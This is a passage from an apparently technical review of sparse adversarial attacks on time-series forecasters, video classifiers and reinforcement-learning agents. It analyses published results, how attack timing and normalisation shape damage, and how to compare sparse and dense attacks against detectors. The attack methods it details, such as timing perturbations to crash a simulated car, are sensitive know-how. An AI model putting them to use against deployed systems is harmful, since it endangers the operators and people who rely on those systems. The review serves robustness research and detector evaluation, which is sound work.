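A neural forecaster is not linear, so part of the distortion can remain in the forecast. Suppose the model has learned that the daily peak is two standard deviations above the mean, and predicts ẑ = 2 for that hour whatever else the window contains. The forecast for the peak is 2 on the clean window and 2 × 1.195 + 0.15 = 2.54 after the attack, or 27% higher. The error comes from reversing the normalisation, which applies the distorted mean and standard deviation to a correct prediction.

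How far this applies depends on the scaling method:

- Chronos divides the window by a mean and then sorts the results into bins, so rescaling can move an untouched value into a different bin and turn it into a different token.
- Chronos-2, a later version, also applies a function (arcsinh) that compresses large values, as Stepka and colleagues report. It does so after standardizing the window, by which time the altered values have already moved the mean and standard deviation.
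- Toto, the model in *This Time is Different* (2025), scales each timestep by running statistics of the values up to that point, with weak information from the whole window added. An altered value thus mainly affects the scaling of itself and later timesteps.
- The sources disagree about TimeMoE. Zhang and colleagues list it as using RevIN, while Stepka and colleagues conclude from its released code that it standardizes each series globally and does not scale individual windows. If so, a few altered values in one window would hardly affect the others.

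Forecasters could also scale a series by its median and interquartile range. Changing five of 100 values by any amount moves the median by at most five places in the sorted order.

A study at the particle physics laboratory CERN shows that normalization can also hinder the attacker. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) examines a neural network that helps operators align a crystal in the Large Hadron Collider. As the crystal rotates, the network normalizes each window of readings from two beam-loss monitors and then classifies it. Fink and colleagues point out that changing only one value in a normalized window would make its mean nonzero, so no real readings could produce the altered window.

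They then tested dense attacks on 296 windows. When the attack treated the mean and standard deviation as fixed at their clean values, it appeared to fail on 77.7% of the windows. The same attacks failed on 86.8% when run through the real pipeline, which recomputes both statistics. Some perturbations had appeared to work only because the statistics were held fixed.

### What happened to six foundation models under attack

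Zhang and colleagues attacked TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS on eight public datasets, covering road traffic, cloud computing, electricity, solar power, sales, weather and births. The input window was 128 timesteps. They tested values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for both the perturbation ratio r and the nominal amplitude bound ε.

The table shows the lowest and highest scores across the eight datasets for untargeted attacks. A score of 1 means the attack doubled the forecasting error. SimBA is a black-box attack that tries one direction of change at a time and keeps the change if it strengthens the attack. PGD needs gradients, so it can't be used on Chronos or TabPFN-TS.

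| Model | Patches | Decoding | PGD (white-box) | SimBA (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | Yes | Autoregressive | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | No | Autoregressive | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | Yes | One pass | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | Yes | One pass | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | No | Autoregressive | – | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | No | One pass | – | 0.52 to 2.50 |

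TimesFM is by far the most vulnerable to PGD. Neither its patching nor its autoregressive decoding explains this by itself, because UniTS also uses patches, TimeMoE also decodes autoregressively, and both hold up much better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TimeMoE's routing disrupts the gradients PGD depends on, and that UniTS benefits from training on several tasks. Because the models also differ in size and training data, the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one design choice.

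The table also doesn't isolate sparsity, because each score is an average over all 16 combinations of r and ε. A quarter of those combinations are dense attacks, and the sparsest still change 32 of the 128 timesteps (25%), compared with 10% in Liu and Jiang's Temporally Sparse Attack. In a separate analysis of the budget, Zhang and colleagues found that untargeted attacks did more damage as either r or ε grew. The effect of targeted attacks levelled off, and a larger budget sometimes pushed the forecast past its target.

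By default, the attacker in these tests changes the final rL timesteps of the window, an unbroken run of 32 at r = 0.25, rather than searching for the best ones. To justify this, Zhang and colleagues computed the gradient of the attack's objective at every timestep and counted how often each position was among the 25 with the largest gradients in its window. Positions close to the forecast appeared most often. Moirai was also sensitive at particular positions across datasets, possibly because of its patches.

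This kind of count shows which positions rank highest but not by how much, and a gradient describes only very small changes. A direct test would place the same budget at the end of the window, at the start and at the timesteps with the largest gradients, then compare the errors. Without that test, the position result is good evidence of where these models are sensitive but weaker evidence that the last rL timesteps are the best ones to attack.

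Zhang and colleagues also found that a longer window can make the attack more damaging. With PGD at r = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, lengthening the window from 128 to 512 timesteps increased the forecasting error more than sevenfold. But r stayed the same, so the number of altered timesteps also grew, from 64 to 256. If every timestep had equal influence and the effects simply added up, altering four times as many would move the forecast four times as far. The remaining increase may come from the longer window itself or from effects that don't simply add up. Altering 64 timesteps at both lengths (r = 0.125 for the longer window) would separate the two explanations.

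Su and colleagues observed the opposite trend with dense attacks on SegRNN, a small recurrent forecaster. The error under attack fell as they lengthened its window from 48 to 120 timesteps. They say the extra context makes the forecasts more stable. But they plot the total error under attack, not the increase over the clean error, so part of the fall may reflect better clean forecasts.

The targeted attacks provide the clearest evidence that changes to the input spread across the output. Each attack is scored by the share of the distance between the clean forecast and the target that it closes. PGD closed 78% of the distance when the target was TimesFM's forecast with a slow drift added, 58% when it was the forecast flipped upside down, and 29% when it differed from the clean forecast only in the last quarter of the horizon.

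The attack on the last quarter left TimeMoE's forecast nearly five times as far from the target as it had started, and UniTS's about seven times as far. A target that changes only a quarter of the horizon starts closer to the clean forecast, so any disturbance elsewhere greatly increases the relative distance. Still, the results fit Zhang and colleagues' view that it is hard to move one part of a forecast without disturbing the rest.

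### The same reading in successive windows

Each attack in these tests targets a single window. On a live hourly feed with a 96-hour window, one altered reading affects up to 96 successive forecasts and may help the attacker in only some of them.

In the simple forecaster described above, raising one reading distorts only the forecasts made in that hour, because by the next hour the reading is no longer the last. In a model that uses patches, each one-timestep slide of the window moves every reading to a new place within its patch or into the neighbouring patch, where the model may weigh it differently. The effect on normalization lasts longer, because a mean does not depend on the order of the values. Five raised readings shift the mean of a 100-value window by the same 0.15 for as long as all five remain inside it.

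By default, Zhang and colleagues' tests alter the last 32 timesteps of each window. To maintain this in a live feed, the attacker has to change every new reading, so the attack is no longer sparse, and after 128 timesteps the whole window is altered. Less frequent forecasts let the attacker change fewer readings, but the altered ones still accumulate. If the operator makes one forecast a day from a 96-hour window and the attacker alters the ten hours before each run, 40 hours of the window, or 42%, are altered after four days.

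Attacks that choose their timesteps separately in each window have a similar problem. One of these, Su and colleagues' AAIM, computes a dense perturbation, masks timesteps to find which matter most, and keeps the changes only at those timesteps. If it chooses different timesteps in successive windows, the altered readings can add up to a large part of the series, even though the perturbation in each window is sparse.

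Attacks optimised separately for each window also change the same reading in contradictory ways, because its gradient differs from window to window. Su and colleagues therefore require the attacker to use a single perturbation for each reading in every window that contains it, which they call a temporally unified adversarial perturbation. Their method, MI-TGAM, sums each reading's gradients across all the windows that contain it and steps in the direction of the total. It repeats this ten times, using momentum to smooth the steps.

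To compare methods, they also made existing attacks consistent by picking one of the conflicting values at random for each reading. The table shows how much each attack raised the mean squared error of TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster, on road traffic data. Every attack could change each value by up to 10%, and both the window and the horizon were 96 timesteps.

| Attack | A separate perturbation for each window | One shared perturbation per reading |
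|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| PGD | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| MI-TGAM | – | 15.5% |

The fall from 85.9% to 3.8% overstates how much the consistency constraint weakens an attack, because a random mixture of values tuned for different windows is a poor attack. MI-TGAM gives a fairer comparison because it optimises under the constraint, but it still does less than a fifth of the damage that FGSM does when it can give the same timestep different values in different windows. Across the four forecasters tested, MI-TGAM raised the mean squared error by an average of 9.5% on traffic data and 25.7% on electricity consumption, where one model's error rose by 55.6%.

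Even these figures depend on information that an attacker on a live feed could not have. The last window to contain a reading ends 95 timesteps after it, and MI-TGAM compares the forecast from that window with the true values of the next 96 timesteps. For hourly data, the attacker would need readings from almost eight days into the future. MI-TGAM is therefore better suited to tampering with a stored series than to altering readings as they arrive.

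Fink and colleagues tested whether one perturbation could mislead the CERN classifier in several neighbouring windows. They expected an attack to vanish as the window moved if it relied on network features that respond differently to shifted input, and to persist otherwise. On one recorded scan, they optimised a single perturbation, localised in time, over windows 190 to 205. It consistently changed the classification from "channeling", meaning the crystal is well aligned, to "partial well", a weaker effect that operators want to avoid. Because the demonstration used only one scan and neighbouring windows share all but one of their readings, it provides little evidence of how long the effect would last as the altered readings moved further back.

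MI-TGAM is a dense attack, but a sparse version could alter only the readings with the largest summed gradients. It would probably choose different readings from an attack on one window. In a long series, nearly every reading occupies every position in the window at some point, including the sensitive positions next to the forecast, so position no longer distinguishes one reading from another. The attacker has to look instead for readings that matter in many windows, such as an unusual peak.

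## Attacks on a few moments in video and in control tasks

A video classifier takes a clip and returns a label such as "rowing". Each frame is one timestep and holds thousands of pixel values. A sparse attack alters only a few frames, though it may change every pixel in them. The basic results on such attacks date from 2018 to 2021. Research on attacking agents that play games or drive simulated cars began in 2017. An agent's output affects what it observes next, so the attacker also has to decide when to intervene.

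### How one altered frame changes the label of a clip

*Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (Inkawhich et al., 2018) describes an attack on a classifier that uses optical flow, the estimated movement of each point between one frame and the next. The classifier takes 11 frames, computes the 10 flow fields between neighbouring frames, and labels the action from those fields. Altering any frame except the first or last therefore distorts two flow fields, one on each side.

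They tested three attacks on UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 short clips of human actions. The dense attack applies FGSM to all 11 frames of a clip. The other two rank the frames by average gradient size, alter the top one, and move on to the next if the classifier still labels the clip correctly. One computes the gradients once, and the other recomputes them after every failed attempt. Without an attack, the classifier labelled 74.0% of the 11-frame clips correctly.

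| Attack | Accuracy, smallest ε | Frames altered | Accuracy, largest ε | Frames altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frames at once | 25.7% | 11 | 12.9% | 11 |
| One by one, gradients computed once | 25.3% | 2.4 | 11.1% | 2.8 |
| One by one, gradients recomputed | 3.8% | 2.9 | 0.1% | 2.1 |

The frame counts are averages over successful attacks. The second attack could not do worse than the first, because if it fails at every earlier stage, it alters all 11 frames in the same way as the first. It usually succeeded long before that point. Recomputing the gradients made a much larger difference to accuracy, because the best second change depends on the first, as the six-timestep forecasting example showed.

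In the experiments by Inkawhich and colleagues, nearly 60% of successful attacks altered a single frame when the attacker computed the gradients once, and just over 40% did when the attacker recomputed them. Their statement that most successful attacks altered a single frame is therefore true only of the first version. Both versions alter the first frame identically, so they have the same number of one-frame successes. The percentage is lower with recomputed gradients because that version also succeeds on many more clips that need two or more altered frames.

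The stronger version's lead over the dense attack shrank on classifiers that computed optical flow by other methods. At the largest ε, it fell from about 13 percentage points to 6 on one classifier and 3 on another.

In the optical-flow classifier, an altered frame directly affects only the flow on either side of it. A recurrent network can carry the effect further, because it reads the frames in order and passes a running memory from each one to the next. Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, attacked classifiers of this kind, also on UCF-101. They penalised the perturbation by its ℓ2,1 norm:

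‖E‖₂,₁ = ‖E₁‖₂ + ‖E₂‖₂ + … + ‖E_T‖₂

where E_t is the perturbation of frame t and T is the number of frames. Suppose the attacker takes a perturbation of size 1 in one frame and splits it into two halves of size 0.5 in two frames. The ordinary ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation falls to about 0.71, so an attacker who minimises it has a reason to spread the changes out. The ℓ2,1 norm stays at 1, which removes that reason.

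With this penalty, the perturbation shrank almost to zero in the later frames, yet the network still mislabelled them. Wei and colleagues then allowed changes only in the first few frames of 40-frame clips:

| Frames altered | Clips mislabelled | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

The sparser attacks made larger changes. The mean change was about 28 times as large when one frame was altered as when 40 were, so these results aren't a comparison of sparse and dense attacks under the same amplitude bound. The effect also wore off in some clips. In one of four examples with eight altered frames, the network labelled the last four frames correctly again.

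The attack worked better on models with longer memory. When Wei and colleagues altered the first 20 frames, they fooled a basic recurrent network on 95.2% of clips, and LSTM and GRU networks, which retain information for longer, on 100%. A model with no memory, which pools the features of all frames, still mislabelled 87.3%. The attack therefore doesn't require memory, at least when the attacker alters half of the clip, because those frames also shift the pooled average.

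Later work achieved stronger results on I3D, a network that combines frames by convolution. The attack in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) selects influential frames with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. It then distorts the selected frames slightly and adds noise. Altering one frame fooled I3D in 99.5% to 100% of cases. The study measures visibility by structural similarity between images, so its perturbations are hard to compare with those of attacks that limit a norm. A single altered frame may also differ noticeably from its neighbours, which would help detectors that compare frames.

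### What changes when the model acts

A classifier's label doesn't change the video clip, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning changes its own future input. The agent is trained to collect as much reward as possible over a whole episode, such as one game. At each step, it receives an observation, such as a game screen, and chooses an action according to its policy. The action changes the state of the game and so the next observation. If one altered observation makes a simulated car steer left, the following observations come from a car further to the left, even if the attacker does nothing more.

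However, many wrong actions do not reduce the agent's reward. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from the video game Pong. At step 25, the ball is far from the agent's paddle, and perturbing the observation has no effect on the reward. At step 84, the ball is close, and a small perturbation changes the agent's action from up to down, so it misses the ball.

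Earlier that year, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, had shown that game-playing agents are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, using four Atari games and three training algorithms. Lin and colleagues took their attack, which perturbs every observation, as the dense baseline. Their own attacker solves

minimise the expected total reward over b and δ

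subject to b_t ∈ {0, 1} and b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

where the agent receives s_t + b_tδ_t in place of the observation s_t, L is the length of the episode, and Γ is the largest number of steps that the attacker may alter. There are 2^L possible patterns of attack before applying the limit. The attacker also cannot inspect the whole sequence in advance, as an attacker on a stored forecasting window can, because later observations depend on what the agent does.

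### Attacking when the agent strongly prefers one action

Lin and colleagues therefore used a simple rule, which they call the strategically-timed attack. For an agent whose policy assigns a probability π to each action, they compute

c(s_t) = max π(s_t, a) − min π(s_t, a)

where the maximum and minimum are over all available actions a. The attacker intervenes whenever c is at least a threshold β. If the probabilities of three actions are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, then c = 0.86, which suggests that the choice matters. If they are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, then c = 0.01, and any action is probably about as good as another. Some agents, such as those trained by the DQN algorithm, estimate the future reward of each action instead of giving probabilities. For these, the attacker first converts the estimates into probabilities.

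The threshold β controls how often the attacker intervenes, but it doesn't enforce the limit Γ. An attacker with a strict limit has to find a suitable β by trial and error, or stop after Γ interventions and perhaps miss a better opportunity later.

Once the rule selects a step, the attacker looks for a perturbation that makes the agent take its least preferred action. Lin and colleagues used an optimisation method by Carlini and Wagner and stopped it when the largest pixel change fell below 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than two of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image.

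They tested the attack on five Atari games (Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command) with agents trained by the DQN and A3C algorithms. On average, the strategically-timed attack reduced the reward as much as the dense attack while altering 25% of the steps. The DQN agents were more vulnerable than the A3C agents in most of the games, but not in Pong. This comparison keeps the damage equal, which also matters when comparing how easily detectors catch sparse and dense attacks.

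These agents read the last four screens together, so each screen appears in four successive observations. In the formula, the attacker perturbs each observation separately, so the agent may receive an altered copy of a screen at one step and a clean copy at the next. An attacker who tampers with the video feed before it reaches the agent could not do this, and neither could an attacker on a live sensor feed.

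### Attacking when there is most to lose

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, instead used the agent's value function, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from the current state onwards. They perturbed a frame with FGSM only when this estimate exceeded 1.4, and found this more efficient than perturbing every frame. The agent was playing Pong, according to the survey *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018).

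They also tried two fixed schedules. One perturbed only every tenth frame. The other computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between, which saves computation but is still a dense attack.

A high value means the agent expects a lot of reward, but its next action may not matter. In Pong, once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the agent will score whatever it does. Its estimated value should be high then, but an attack would achieve nothing.

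A strong preference can also be misleading. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the strategically-timed attack tended to intervene on a straight stretch of road in the driving simulator TORCS. The agent earns more reward there and strongly prefers to keep going straight. One wrong movement of the wheel does little harm on a straight road, but it can cause a crash near a corner, where the car is less stable.

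Their critical-point attack predicts the harm directly:

1. Train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Predict the state M steps ahead if the agent acts normally.
3. Predict the state M steps ahead for each possible sequence of N forced actions.
4. Compare the danger of the normal and forced outcomes. If the largest difference exceeds a threshold, carry out that sequence. Otherwise, wait one step and repeat.

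In the driving task, the attacker measured danger by the car's distance from the centre of the road, with N = 1 and M = 3, and compared 200 steering angles at each step. In one example, the attacker intervened at step 64 because the attack predicted serious damage at step 67. In tests on a recorded drive, the method identified the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy.

For this method, someone has to define danger for each task, and the predictor needs a lot of training data, about 20 million frames in these experiments. The method also depends on how predictable the environment is. Lin and colleagues had run into the same problem with a second attack, which used predicted video frames to steer an agent towards a chosen state. That attack often worked over fewer than 40 steps, but was less effective in the two games with several randomly moving enemies.

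In the antagonist attack, Sun and colleagues trained a second agent, the antagonist, to decide when to intervene, so the attacker does not have to define danger. The antagonist's reward is the negative of the victim's. At each step, it outputs a number p and a wrong action for the victim to take, and the attacker intervenes if p exceeds 0.5. The attack stops once it reaches its limit on interventions. The antagonist can learn to save its interventions for moments when they will cause lasting harm, but this takes millions of frames of practice against the victim.

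The table shows how many steps each attack had to alter to reduce the reward substantially.

| Task | Strategically-timed | Critical-point | Antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 (9.0% of steps) | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 (4.5%) | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS driving | about 80 (20%) | 1 | – |
| Inverted pendulum | – | – | 2 |
| Hopper | – | – | 1 |
| Half-cheetah | – | – | 5 |
| Walker | – | – | 3 |

Sun and colleagues contrast their results with the 25% that Lin and colleagues reported, but in their own tests the older attack needed far fewer steps than that in both Atari games. The new attack reduced the number from five or six to two. Six steps at a rate of 9% implies a stretch of about 67 steps, so the Atari counts probably refer to one life or rally, not a whole game. The driving result is more striking, but that comparison used a special agent with only seven steering positions, because the preference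 score requires a fixed list of actions.

Both research groups argue that altering fewer steps makes an attack harder to detect. Their experiments measured lost reward but did not test a detector, so they provide no direct evidence for that claim.

Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also trained an attacker to choose its moments, but replaced the fixed limit with a penalty for attacking often. One part of the attacker's reward is the share of its attacks that change the victim's action, minus the share of steps at which it attacks. The other part grows as the victim's total reward falls. Li et al. object to threshold rules because someone has to set the threshold by hand and the rules ignore long-term effects.

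### World models and attacks at regular intervals

The Atari agents above choose actions from a few recent screens. Many newer agents use a world model, a network that maintains a summary of the situation and predicts how it will change. This summary, called the latent state, is updated with each new observation, so one altered frame can affect later decisions through the latent state as well as through the agent's actions.

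In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this on four Dreamer-family agents: Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro. The timing tests used four of the benchmark's 20 simulated robotics and continuous-control tasks. The attacker had full access to the agent and used FGSM or ten steps of PGD. The five attack objectives were to change the agent's action probabilities, make its actions more random, lower its value estimate, shift its latent state, and make the latent state inconsistent with the model's own prediction.

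The attacker altered every frame, one half of the episode, or every n-th frame. The table shows the results for R2-Dreamer, averaged over the five objectives. The scores summarise performance over amplitude bounds from 0 to 0.12, with 1 meaning maximum performance at every bound.

| Frames altered | Random noise | Optimised attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.912 | 0.515 | 0.397 |
| First half | 0.935 | 0.712 | 0.223 |
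| Second half | 0.936 | 0.782 | 0.154 |
| Every 2nd | 0.922 | 0.740 | 0.182 |
| Every 4th | 0.954 | 0.934 | 0.020 |
| Every 6th | 0.962 | 0.953 | 0.009 |

Altering every fourth frame did only about 5% as much additional damage as altering them all. Zhang, Tan and colleagues conclude that clean frames help the agent correct its latent state if enough of them arrive between attacks. But Lin and colleagues matched their dense attack by attacking a quarter of the steps. Their attacker chose which steps to attack, while the benchmark's attacker followed a fixed schedule. The tasks also differ, since a single mistake can lose a point in Pong, while a robot can often correct a brief wrong movement. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how much damage a well-timed sparse attack could do against a world model.

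As a simplified model of memory, suppose each altered frame adds an error of 1 to the latent state, and half of the existing error remains after each step. If every frame is altered, the error approaches 2 (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …). If every fourth frame is altered, the error swings between about 1.07 and 0.13 and averages 0.5. The average error therefore falls to a quarter, in proportion to the number of altered frames, but the measured damage fell much further. The agents apparently tolerate small or brief errors and perform badly only when errors are large or persistent.

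The two half-episode attacks provide the best evidence that damage outlasts the attack. Both altered the same number of frames, but attacking the first half did more harm. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute this to errors that remain in the agent's latent state. The physical state of the simulation could also explain it. If the attack makes a simulated walker fall over, the walker is still on the ground when clean frames return, and even an agent with no memory would need time to get it back up. Replacing the agent's latent state at the halfway point with one computed from clean frames, while leaving the walker where it is, could separate the two explanations. Any damage that remained would come from the walker's position.

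## Comparing a sparse attack fairly with a dense one

A detector may miss a sparse attack because the attack changes few timesteps, or because it does little damage and leaves little trace. To tell which, an experimenter has to compare it with a dense attack that has the same amplitude bound, perturbation energy or effect on the forecast. Matching the attacks on one of these usually makes them differ on the other two.

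### Equal amplitude, equal energy or equal effect

Under the same amplitude bound ε, both attackers can change a value by at most ε, but the sparse attacker can change fewer values. This comparison measures how much damage an attacker can still do with access to only part of the window. It suits cases where something outside the attacker's control, such as a plausibility check on every reading, limits the size of each change.

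Giving both attacks the same limit on perturbation size is a poor basis for comparing detection rates. The dense attacker could use any perturbation that the sparse attacker can, so the sparse attack is never stronger if both attackers find their best option. If a detector misses more of the sparse inputs, they may just be closer to clean ones. An attacker who changes one value by a negligible amount would evade every detector but do no harm.

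At equal energy, a sparse attack makes larger changes than a dense one, at fewer timesteps. If each attack changes all the values it alters by the same amount, the sparse attack's amplitude is 1/√f times the dense attack's, where f is the fraction of timesteps altered. This factor is 1.58 for f = 0.4 and 3.16 for f = 0.1. Comparing attacks at equal energy shows the effect of concentrating a perturbation of fixed total size, which may do more or less damage than spreading it out. Liu, Park and colleagues use "energy" differently, for their cap on the change to any single value, which is an amplitude bound in the terms used here.

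A matched-effect comparison tunes both attacks to do about the same damage and then compares how often the detector catches each one. This test is most useful for an attacker who needs a certain forecasting error and wants to know which attack is less likely to be noticed. The evaluation of the strategically-timed attack on game-playing agents matched the damage but did not compare detection rates.

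Comparing attacks that have equal effect can also mislead, because it does not limit the amplitude of the changes. A sparse attack may match a dense one only by using values that a simple range check would reject, such as negative electricity demand. The result also depends on how damage is measured and how well each attacker uses the available timesteps.

### The cost of equal effect in a linear model

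Suppose a forecaster predicts one future value as a weighted sum of L past ones:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Lx_L

Let W be the total absolute weight, |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_L|. An FGSM step shifts the forecast by εW, the most the amplitude bound allows. This is a special case of a lemma in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022), which states that a linear model's worst-case error is its clean error plus the attack budget times a norm of the weights. For an amplitude bound, that norm is W.

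Now suppose a sparse attacker alters a fraction f of the timesteps, and these carry a share s of W. With amplitude ε′, the shift is ε′sW. Setting the two shifts equal gives

ε′ = ε / s

The dense attack has energy Lε² and the sparse attack has energy fL(ε/s)², so

sparse energy / dense energy = f / s²

The sparse attack needs a larger amplitude if the other timesteps carry any weight. It needs less energy only if s exceeds √f. Choosing the timesteps with the largest weights ensures that s is at least f, but this doesn't guarantee lower energy because √f is larger than f (0.63 for f = 0.4 and 0.32 for f = 0.1).

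The table gives all figures relative to the dense attack.

| Fraction altered (f) | Share of weight (s) | Effect at equal amplitude | Effect at equal energy | Amplitude for equal effect | Energy for equal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40% | 63% | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 79% | 2× | 1.6× |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 70% | 111% | 1.43× | 0.82× |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 32% | 10× | 10× |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 20% | 63% | 5× | 2.5× |
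| 0.1 | 0.5 | 50% | 158% | 2× | 0.4× |

The result of the comparison depends mostly on how unevenly the model weights the timesteps. Liu and Jiang altered a tenth of them (f = 0.1). If the model weights all timesteps equally, a sparse attack of that size needs ten times the energy of a dense one to have the same effect. If those timesteps carry half the total weight, it needs only 0.4 times the energy.

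In two rows, the sparse attack does more damage than the dense attack at equal energy, even though a dense attacker could copy any sparse perturbation. This dense attack changes every value by the same amount, which uses energy on timesteps that barely matter. An attacker limited only by energy would change each value in proportion to its weight.

Suppose there are ten timesteps, four with weight 1.75 and six with weight 0.5, so that f = 0.4 and s = 0.7. To shift the forecast by 10, a dense attack that changes every timestep equally needs 10 units of energy, and the sparse attack needs 8.16. A dense attack that changes each timestep in proportion to its weight needs only 7.27. The same lemma, applied to a limit on the ℓ2 norm, implies that no sparse perturbation needs less energy than the best dense one. A sparse attack may therefore appear to need less energy only because it was compared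 with an inefficient dense attack.

### Where real forecasters depart from this

The formula is an illustration and can't predict the figures for a foundation model. A linear approximation of a neural forecaster is less accurate for a sparse attack than for a dense one, because the sparse attack makes larger changes. Normalization also departs from the formula because it links the timesteps.

A forecast with many steps has a separate set of input weights for each step. The same ten input hours might carry 70% of the weight for the first predicted hour and 30% for the last. A sparse and a dense attack can therefore produce the same average error while distorting different parts of the forecast.

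Increasing an attack's amplitude doesn't always increase its effect, as Zhang and colleagues found with targeted attacks. If a sparse attack's effect levels off below the dense attack's, no amplitude will make the two effects equal. If the sparse attack's effect rises and then falls, two amplitudes may give the same effect, and a detector may treat them very differently.

The choice of error measure also affects the comparison. A shift of 0.4 adds 0.16 to the squared error of a forecast that was exactly right. If the forecast was already off by 0.5 in the same direction, the same shift adds 0.56. Matching attacks on mean squared error therefore gives extra weight to windows that the model already forecasts badly.

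Relative scores can exaggerate an attack's success when the clean error is low, as Zhang and colleagues warn. In their tests against TimesFM, PGD scored about twice as high on US births (30.28) as on cloud-computing data (14.59). The clean errors were 0.02 and 0.91 on their normalised scale, so PGD raised the error by roughly 0.6 on the births data and 13 on the cloud data. For this reason, they also plot the absolute error against the budget.

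### How Ma and colleagues matched their attacks

Ma and colleagues compared a sparse attack with a dense one on the Northern Illinois electricity data, aiming for a similar effect from each, with TimesFM as the forecaster. The dense attack was DGA, the query-based method of Liu, Jiang and colleagues. The sparse attack altered 40% of the timesteps, or about 102 in a window of 256. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that its effect was slightly smaller than DGA's.

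| Input to TimesFM | MAE | MSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.257 | 0.182 | 77.4% |
| Dense attack | 0.425 | 0.330 | 59.0% |
| Sparse attack, 40% of timesteps | 0.403 | 0.311 | 61.2% |

The dense attack raised the MAE by 0.168 and the sparse attack raised it by 0.146, about 87% as much. The ratio is also about 87% for the increase in MSE, and it is 88% for the fall in R². The R² figure is hardly independent of the MSE figure, because R² is a rescaled MSE.

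The two attacks are close enough in strength for a useful comparison. The sparse attack is the weaker one, which probably makes it harder to detect, but the detector still caught it slightly more often. The difference in strength therefore probably doesn't explain that result.

Other explanations remain possible, because Ma and colleagues don't report how they chose the timesteps, what amplitude the sparse attack used, or how much the results varied across repeated runs. They used a perturbation scale of 0.2 for the dense attacks, but for the sparse attack they say only that the change at each altered timestep was larger.

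If extra error is proportional to the shift in the forecast, the linear formula implies that a sparse attack needs roughly 0.87/s times the dense amplitude to achieve 87% of the dense effect. With randomly chosen timesteps, s would be about 0.4, the amplitude about 0.43 and the energy 1.9 times that of the dense attack. With well-chosen timesteps and s = 0.7, the amplitude would be about 0.25 and the energy 0.62 times that of the dense attack. The published figures fit either case. Because poorly chosen timesteps force the attacker to make larger changes, a detector might catch an attack that uses them but miss a better sparse attack.

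The dense attack was also weak. At the same scale of 0.2, PGD added 0.408 to the MAE on this dataset, about 2.4 times as much as DGA. If the effect were proportional to the amplitude, PGD could match DGA's damage at a scale of about 0.08. Comparing the sparse attack with a dense attack that efficient might give quite a different result. An experimenter could instead run PGD on TimesFM at r = 0.4 and r = 1 with the same target and tune both runs to the same effect, which would leave the number of altered timesteps as the main difference.

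### A comparison at equal amplitude

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues compared their selective attack with a non-selective one at the same amplitude bounds. They used a small convolutional network that forecasts household electricity use one minute ahead. Their detector estimates how many dimensions an input's neighbourhood has within the model's internal representation, and they scored it by F1. This is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial) and recall (the share of adversarial inputs that are flagged). Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the damage. These are some of the results for BIM:

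| Attack | ε | RMSE at attacked timesteps | Detector's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 0.05 | 0.280 | 0.248 |
| Non-selective | 0.05 | 0.129 | 0.434 |
| Non-selective | 0.15 | 0.287 | 0.556 |

At ε = 0.05, the selective attack produced 2.17 times the error of the non-selective one, and the detector scored worse against it. The largest ratio in the study, 2.42, came from a second dataset. Both ratios compare the two attacks with each other, not with the clean error. The attacks in the first and third rows can be roughly compared at equal effect, since their RMSEs are close (0.280 and 0.287), and the detector's F1 is again lower against the selective attack.

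The RMSE covers only the timesteps at which each attack acted, and the selective attack acts when the model's prediction interval is unusually wide. A wide interval normally indicates low confidence. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues treat it as a sign of confidence, though they also note that intervals widen in volatile periods. The selective attack may therefore act when the clean forecast is already poor. The clean RMSE at the same timesteps would show how much of the error came from the attack.

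F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test set. Suppose a detector flags 80% of adversarial inputs and 10% of clean ones. Its F1 is 0.84 if half the inputs are adversarial, but 0.59 if a tenth are. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues say they kept the attack rates roughly equal, but they also describe the non-selective attack as acting at every timestep.

They attribute the lower F1 to clean inputs that the detector wrongly flagged, and say it still caught a large fraction of the attacks. If so, the selective attack mainly raised the FRR, which inconveniences the operator but doesn't help the attacker avoid detection. Separate FAR and FRR figures would have shown this.

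### What a complete comparison would report

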